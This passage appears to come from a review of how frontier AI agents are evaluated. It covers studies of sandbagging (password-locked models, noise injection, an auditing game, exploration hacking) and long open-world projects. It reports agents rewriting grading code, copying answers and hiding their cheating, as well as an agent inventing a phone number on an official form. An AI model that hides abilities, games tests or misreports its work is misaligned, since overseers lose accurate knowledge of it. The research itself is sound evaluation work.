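|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | $2.33 |
| Maximum | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | $31.42 |

The improvement in crash inputs is too large to attribute to luck. The paired test used earlier for hints gives p < 0.005 even in the least favourable case. The evidence of improvement on exploits is a little weaker, with five tasks gained and none lost (p = 0.06).

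In one task, Codex with maximum reasoning traced a flaw in the code for network addresses, checked that it corrupted memory, and built an exploit. Without reasoning, it spent the run feeding random inputs to an unrelated part of the program. Commands that timed out took up part of that run, so reasoning doesn't account for all of the difference.

A run with maximum reasoning cost more than 13 times as much as a run without reasoning. Thirteen runs without reasoning would surely have produced more than six crash inputs, but it isn't clear whether they would have reached 18 or produced any exploits. A comparison at equal cost would show whether reasoning is the better use of the budget. The existing comparison shows only that a low-effort test can badly understate what the model can do.

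Safeguards can hide ability in much the same way. Codex's refusals in *BountyBench* lowered its score without showing that it lacked the skill. Wijayadi and colleagues avoided this problem by using special access programmes for trusted researchers and running their main experiments with safeguards disabled. Their 20% exploit rate for Codex therefore estimates what the model can do for someone who has got past its safeguards. An ordinary customer would presumably succeed less often, so a test of the risk from ordinary customers should leave the safeguards on.

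### Models with a password

Evaluators can't easily check whether their methods expose sandbagging, because they don't know what an untested model is hiding. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, while a second team tries to bring it out without the password.

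Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, worked well. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the whole ability, and training on one kind of task could also unlock abilities behind a different password. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. This is a serious limitation because nobody may be able to write them for a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of human experts.

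*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a method that needs no demonstrations. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may damage whatever suppresses the ability before it damages the ability itself, so the score goes up.

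Across the models prompted to sandbag, between 61% and 100% of single noise trials raised the score by a larger factor than any trial did with the honest version. Noise also improved the password-locked models, but only when they didn't have the password. The best amount of noise varied by model and benchmark, so an evaluator has to try many levels. This is manageable for multiple-choice questions but slow for agent tasks that take hours per run.

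### An audit with two hidden sandbaggers

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test more realistic by setting two teams against each other. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included science questions, programming and hacking puzzles in which the agent uses Python and a command line. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organization FAR.AI ran most of the project.

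The red team made its two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It trained both to imitate a real 8-billion-parameter model instead of telling them to make mistakes, because invented mistakes tend to look suspicious. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on the hacking puzzles. Oak's "password" was a change in the indentation of its tool list from the usual four spaces to two, which unlocked its ability on the puzzles. An evaluator could enter such a password by accident when changing scaffolds, or miss it for years by always using the same one.

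The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. The table shows the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging, before and after the team was allowed to train the models.

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
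| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages at random | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrote that it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The scoring rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team may have been less certain than its percentages suggest, but its ranking of the models was badly wrong.

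Prompting was a major reason the blue team misjudged the models. The team expected changes to the prompt to improve sandbaggers more than honest models, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task. Yew looked suspicious mainly because it did worse than the team expected for a model of its size, but it was a copy of the small reference model the team was comparing it with, plus layers that did nothing.

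In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer from a stronger model raised its score above the level it reached with the password, which exposed it. The same method correctly made the team less suspicious of Maple. But the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking puzzle. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect on its puzzle performance, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it and finished with two correct out of five.

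After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking puzzle, and its score on the puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than remove the lock. It presumably also taught Oak something about the puzzles, or drew out ability that even the original model hadn't shown.

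Fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because honest models can improve with training too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on science questions after training on one example, so it remained under suspicion. This ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model can be made, but it matters to one who wants to know whether the model was holding back.

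The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved, and most of their scores got worse. After the game, adding noise improved performance by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't. That difference is too small to identify a sandbagger reliably. The results come from only two sandbaggers, both made from the same model, so they can't establish how often any method would work. But they show that methods that succeeded on simpler locks can fail when somebody designs the lock to resist them.

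### Locks that resist training

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same models. The table shows accuracy for two versions of a Mistral model, base and instruction-tuned, with two kinds of lock. A circuit-broken model starts with a password lock, and further training then scrambles its internal processing whenever the password is absent. Figures for the last three methods are averages of five trials.

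| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

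No method was best on all four models. Prompting did much better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which is nearly the opposite of what Taylor and colleagues found with Cedar. This may be because Taylor and colleagues trained on an example of the task they were testing, while Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from a fixed set of general-knowledge questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely. On the password-locked base model, accuracy across the five trials had a standard deviation of 17 points, so an evaluator who trained the model only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

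Niyigaba and colleagues developed the last method in the table. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the text. The researchers looked for the heads whose links to related heads weakened most during sandbagging, switched them off, and then trained only those heads on correct answers. Fine-tuning worked better on a model that had only been told to sandbag than on the locked models. It raised Mistral-24B's score on general-knowledge questions from 24% to 68%, compared with 33% for noise and 71% for the attention-head method.

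Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tried to find where in the model the decision to sandbag takes effect. They worked with three small models on multiple-choice science questions. Their idea is that early layers write a signal to sandbag, and a later layer reads this signal when it chooses the answer. Replacing the signal with its honest value should restore the ability, but only after the last layer that writes it and before the answer is fixed. They measured success as

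**recovery = (accuracy after the change − locked accuracy) ÷ (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)**

Changing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs with models that had been prompted, fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning to sandbag. The median recovery was 96%. The method failed in all 15 runs with circuit-broken models, where the changes that block the capability are spread over many layers.

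Tan and colleagues recovered the circuit-broken models with a second method, which inserts a stored trace of the password into the model's processing, but an outside auditor usually wouldn't have the password. Even the single-layer method needs examples of the model answering honestly to copy the right value from. This is less of an obstacle if the model answers honestly on some tasks, since a change worked out on one set of science questions also succeeded on another in 25 of the 33 runs.

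High recovery rates can be misleading when a model's hidden ability is easy to recover. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on such a model does not show that the method is strong, because the lock was weak. Prompting or a little training was often enough to unlock earlier password-locked models, so the success of fine-tuning in 2024 is limited evidence that it would work on a model whose own goals lead it to underperform.

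Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, only a way to score the model's attempts. But it works by strengthening whatever the model did in its successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model almost never succeeds. For example, a model that deliberately succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing a success in a batch of 16. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained models to underperform selectively in this way. The models resisted reinforcement learning on agent tasks in biosecurity and AI research, while still performing well on related tasks. Because the researchers had taught them the strategy, the result shows that such resistance is possible, not that models adopt it by themselves. However, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information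 about their training.

Tests of behaviour also have a theoretical limit. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, considers a model that can make every distinction its evaluator can. Such a model can always answer as though it could make fewer, and if it copies a weaker model exactly, no test based only on its answers can tell the two apart. Harder questions and better scaffolds don't help, because the model can copy the weaker model's answers to those too. Such tests can therefore show that a model is able to make a distinction, but not that it is unable to.

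An exact copy is an extreme case, and real imitations may leave differences that a more perceptive evaluator could notice. The proof also treats a retrained model as a different model, so it doesn't rule out finding hidden abilities by fine-tuning, the method that worked best on Cedar. Outside evaluators often can't retrain the model they're testing, so they have roughly the methods the blue team had when it judged Cedar the safest of the five.

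## Long open-ended projects and the reading of agents' logs

Most of the tests described so far last minutes or hours and end with an automated check. Nobody can write such a check for projects like producing a publishable research paper or running a shop well, which can take an agent days. Evaluators usually run these projects once or a few times and help out when something breaks. They then judge the product and read the log, which records the agent's instructions, its commands and the results.

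### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these tests open-world evaluations and describes them by five features. The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services. The task would take a person days or weeks. There are few tasks, often only one. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. Evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the log closely. A test can lack one of these features and still qualify.

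"Open" refers here to the setting. An open-world evaluation can come with detailed instructions, so it isn't necessarily an open-ended run.

The case for such tests is that benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Developers can train a model on any task precise enough to score automatically, so its scores may rise faster than its general ability. A low score may only mean that a website blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A person can solve the puzzle for the agent in a single long run, but doing this in hundreds of short runs is impractical. The aim is to find out the best an agent can do in favourable conditions, as an early warning of abilities that may soon be common.

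These tests are poor at ranking models, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. Human help also makes it hard to say who did the work. One of the ten projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed asked coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without human guidance, both agents produced solutions that cheated. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could do multi-step calculations absent from the training data. Without a record of the guidance, a reader would credit all of this to the agent.

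The paper makes six recommendations. Evaluators should state which ability they are measuring, record when, why and how people intervened, and publish the logs with an analysis. They should also rehearse the test, monitor the run automatically for problems, and report the cost. Almost every project in the survey left out something important, such as the record of interventions or the logs. The team's own series of tests, CRUX, is meant to follow these recommendations.

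A record of help is most useful if it distinguishes between kinds of help, which a count of interventions doesn't do. Restarting a crashed program gives the agent no information about the task, reminding it where it stored a password gives it a hint, and extending a deadline gives it more time.

### The C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked without internet access for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler, about 100,000 lines of code, could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

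The agents wrote the compiler without anyone working alongside them, but a good deal of human work went into the project.

| | What Carlini supplied | What he left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A compiler with no outside dependencies that could build Linux and match the standard compiler GCC, plus some design choices | How to carry out the design |
| Tests | Existing test suites, scripts for building well-known programs, and new tests for mistakes he noticed | Which failing test to work on next |
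| Scaffold | An endless loop of fresh sessions, a container for each agent, a shared code repository, a way to claim tasks, and special roles such as removing duplicate code | Merging their changes and keeping notes on failed approaches |
| Interventions | Stricter checks when new features kept breaking old ones, and a way to divide up the Linux build | Finding and fixing the bugs |

The last intervention was probably the most important. Building Linux is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini wrote a test that built most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the selected files. This let each agent work on a different bug. Carlini noticed that the project was stuck, worked out why and reorganized it, and there is no evidence from the project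 that the agents would have done this themselves.

He reports spending most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. The task suited this approach unusually well because C already had good test suites and a trusted compiler to compare against. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can implement a well-specified design over a long period, but much weaker evidence that they can manage a project whose progress is hard to measure.

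The model mattered too. When Carlini gave earlier Claude models the same project, Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real program. He doesn't say whether the scaffold and tests stayed the same, so changes to them may explain some of the later improvement.

People disagreed about how good the compiler was. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimizations turned off. The first complaint in its public issue tracker is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program a beginner writes. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, the creator of some of the most widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the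 review is that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important. This fits the division of labour in the table.

### Code that passes its tests

Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* measured this gap by scoring the same code in two ways. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. METR ran the developers' tests, which the agent never saw, and had its own reviewers judge whether the project could accept the code as it stood.

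The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. The reviewers examined 15 submissions and found none acceptable. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke the project's formatting rules. One was also missing part of the core function, which the developers' tests evidently didn't check.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the developers had spent on the whole task, so passing the tests did indicate progress on the task.

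Four passing submissions are too few to show that passing code is never acceptable. By the same calculation as for a run of failures, the true share of passing submissions that are acceptable could be as high as 53%. The result is therefore compatible with a later study, cited by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions to SWE-bench tasks.

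The model in the 2025 test is now old, its scaffold was basic, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR says each fault could be easy to fix individually, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. Such reminders might close some of the gap, but METR didn't test how much they would help. An agent that needs them may still be very useful to a developer, but it can't yet be left to finish the work by itself.

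### Two unpublished research questions

Research tasks may have no tests for an agent to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, could judge the results. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

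Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented graphics processors and full internet access. One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

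The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to outside AI review tools and produced finished documents. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, the agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about such problems beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

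The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and the authors recognized some of their own early ideas in them. The agents did worse when an idea failed. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small experiments with artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he objected to concluding from a few failures that nothing else would.

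The other agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

The set-up may have encouraged this somewhat. When Mythos Preview searched for flaws, it could simply report that it had found nothing, but these agents had to produce a paper, and a negative result was the easiest one to write.

Criticism didn't change the agents' course either. Each had a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished document and never accepted a draft. This reviewer raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but they didn't redesign the experiments. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and these results don't show that the AI reviewer was a good judge. Testing its judgment would require some good papers too, just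 as a test of flaw detection needs some sound code.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain these failures. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. A larger budget might well have helped in that run.

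People intervened three times in the main runs. They worked around a fault in OpenClaw, extended the original deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The rewrite request was feedback on quality, so the papers the authors graded were slightly better than what the agents produced unaided.

Both attempts failed, but a sample of two is consistent with a true success rate as high as 78%, so the study provides almost no evidence about how often agents would fail. No human researcher attempted the questions within six days, so the study also doesn't measure how far the agents fall short of a person under the same limits. It is mainly useful for explaining why the agents failed. That explanation is based on the reviews and, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, on more than a hundred hours of reading logs.

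The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, added a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper". Such preferences could lower a score, but they are unlikely to have turned a good paper into a rejection, because some of the faults were plain. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, even though the agents' instructions mentioned it.

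Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They invited collaborators with other views and published much of the evidence. Some of those collaborators disagree that the failures came from a lack of creativity, and attribute them instead to faulty reasoning or to becoming locked into an early idea.

Another objection, from a reader who commented on the essay, is that budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The Codex run is a partial answer, since most of the same failures appeared with another model in another scaffold. But that run used nearly the same written instructions, so the instructions may have been part of the problem. The fault in OpenClaw may have mattered too. It forced 14 restarts in one run and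 five in the other, and at each restart the agent lost some of what it had been keeping track of. The team doubts that the restarts affected the results, because the run with fewer of them failed in the same ways.

Newer models may do better. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

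### How reading the log changes a score

Logs also matter for ordinary benchmarks. A pass or fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result, and when evaluators read the logs, they find both passes and fails that were scored wrongly.

Some agents pass tests without doing the intended work. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents found the answers to hacking puzzles on blogs or copied a fix from a project's later history. Other agents rewrote the grading code so that it reported success whatever they had done.

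Some failures are equally misleading. Faulty tool use accounts for more than half of the failed tasks in some tests. Graders can also be too strict. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's sets of software tasks, caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to be underestimated by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published computational studies, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. It is unclear from the paper's table whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the true score. If the reported score was 50%, an underestimate of 16 percentage points would mean a true score of 66%, while an underestimate of 16% of the true score would mean about 60%.

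In principle, the correction is simple:

**corrected success rate = (passes − invalid passes + wrongly failed runs) ÷ (all runs − broken runs)**

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs. The logs show that it copied the answer in nine of those passes. Among the 40 failures, the grader rejected correct work in seven, and a broken tool spoiled another five. Excluding the five spoiled runs, the corrected pass rate is (60 − 9 + 7) ÷ (100 − 5), or 61%. The score changes by only about one percentage point, although 21 of the 100 runs were misleading about what the agent could do. A different mix of errors could have changed the score much more.

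The correction is fair only if evaluators examine passes and failures equally closely. The score can only fall if someone checks just the passes for cheating, and it can only rise if a developer checks just the failures for excuses.

The purpose of the reading also determines how thorough it has to be. To show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases, so the search can tolerate false alarms but should miss as few cases as possible. To correct a score, the evaluator needs to know how often the readers miss cases and how often they raise false alarms. These error rates are hard to measure for long projects, whose logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. No person can read that much, so evaluators rely partly on other models to search the logs. A log may also contain things that no score would show, such as OpenAI's o3 reasoning about sandbagging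 on physics questions.

### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes the result depends almost entirely on how evaluators treat the cheating they find. METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that different ways of treating the cheating gave three very different estimates.

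| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test set-up, obtained answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. It had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model.

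If an agent takes the answer to a 20-hour task from a hidden file, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the 20 hours of work, so counting the run as either a failure or a success means assuming an answer. Leaving such runs out left METR with no data for several of its long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving runs out could also bias the estimate upwards if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, because the remaining honest runs would be the ones that were going well.

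The lowest figure is useful for judging how long a task the model can be trusted to complete as asked, but it is a poor measure of skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Sol was no more capable. Even 11.3 hours might be too high, because METR could count only the cheating it detected, and the model had tried to hide some of it.

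Evaluators can measure skill better by closing the loophole and running the task again, as *DistDebug-Bench* did when it deleted the later commits. This works only for loopholes they know about, and a capable model may find others.

### One log, step by step

The first CRUX test shows how readers can use a log to distinguish an agent's own choices from what people gave it. Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the certificates, forms and policies involved. The table divides the main steps based on their account of the log.

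| Step | What people supplied | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | The goal, a Mac it could fully control, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail | Built a breathing-exercise app |
| Submitting | An instruction to avoid needless requests for help | Wrote and published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms, and invented a phone number |
| Waiting for Apple | A scaffold that woke it every five minutes | Passed the checks to subagents and kept shorter notes |
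| Losing its login details | A suggestion to reuse the details it already had | Asked for help, then found a stored key and used that instead |
| Publishing | Approval of the release | Nothing further |

The agent spent about 45 minutes and $25 building and submitting the app. Apple approved it ten days later. Since the team had asked only for a simple app, the agent seems to have come up with the idea itself. Nobody told it what to write in the privacy policy or how to get through the forms, so this part of the run was close to open-ended.

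Waiting for Apple's reply cost about $975. At first the agent spent $35 an hour checking for it, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without being asked, it changed its method and cut the cost to $3 an hour, a small but clear case of an agent noticing a problem and solving it. But the evaluators had helped create the problem by shortening the scaffold's usual interval between checks from 30 minutes to five.

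When the agent lost track of its login details, a team member reminded it that it already had them. The agent then regained access on its own with a stored key, without logging in again. The recovery therefore counts as a guided success. The team classed the reminder as the only avoidable intervention of the five. The others were a restart after the scaffold crashed and steps that Apple or the team's own rules reserved for a person.

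The phone number is harder to interpret. Apple's form required one, and the agent entered a number reserved for use in fiction, although it asked for help with its login details in the same run. The agent made this choice itself, but the evaluators had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which gave it a reason not to ask. Repeating the test without that instruction would show how much the instruction mattered. Nobody noticed the false number until the team read the log. Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so its approval is weak evidence of quality.

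The log is evidence that, given a prepared computer, working accounts and one reminder, the agent could choose and carry out the steps of an unfamiliar official process and manage its own costs while it waited. It didn't have to choose the goal or obtain the accounts and money. The team had spent about eight hours preparing and held two rehearsals to remove faults in the set-up. One success shows that the agent can do the task but not how reliably, since an agent with a 5% success rate could also pass a single test.

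Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the agent never had to change its plans in response to criticism. The research agents did worst at this, and a run in which Apple rejected the first version would have tested it.
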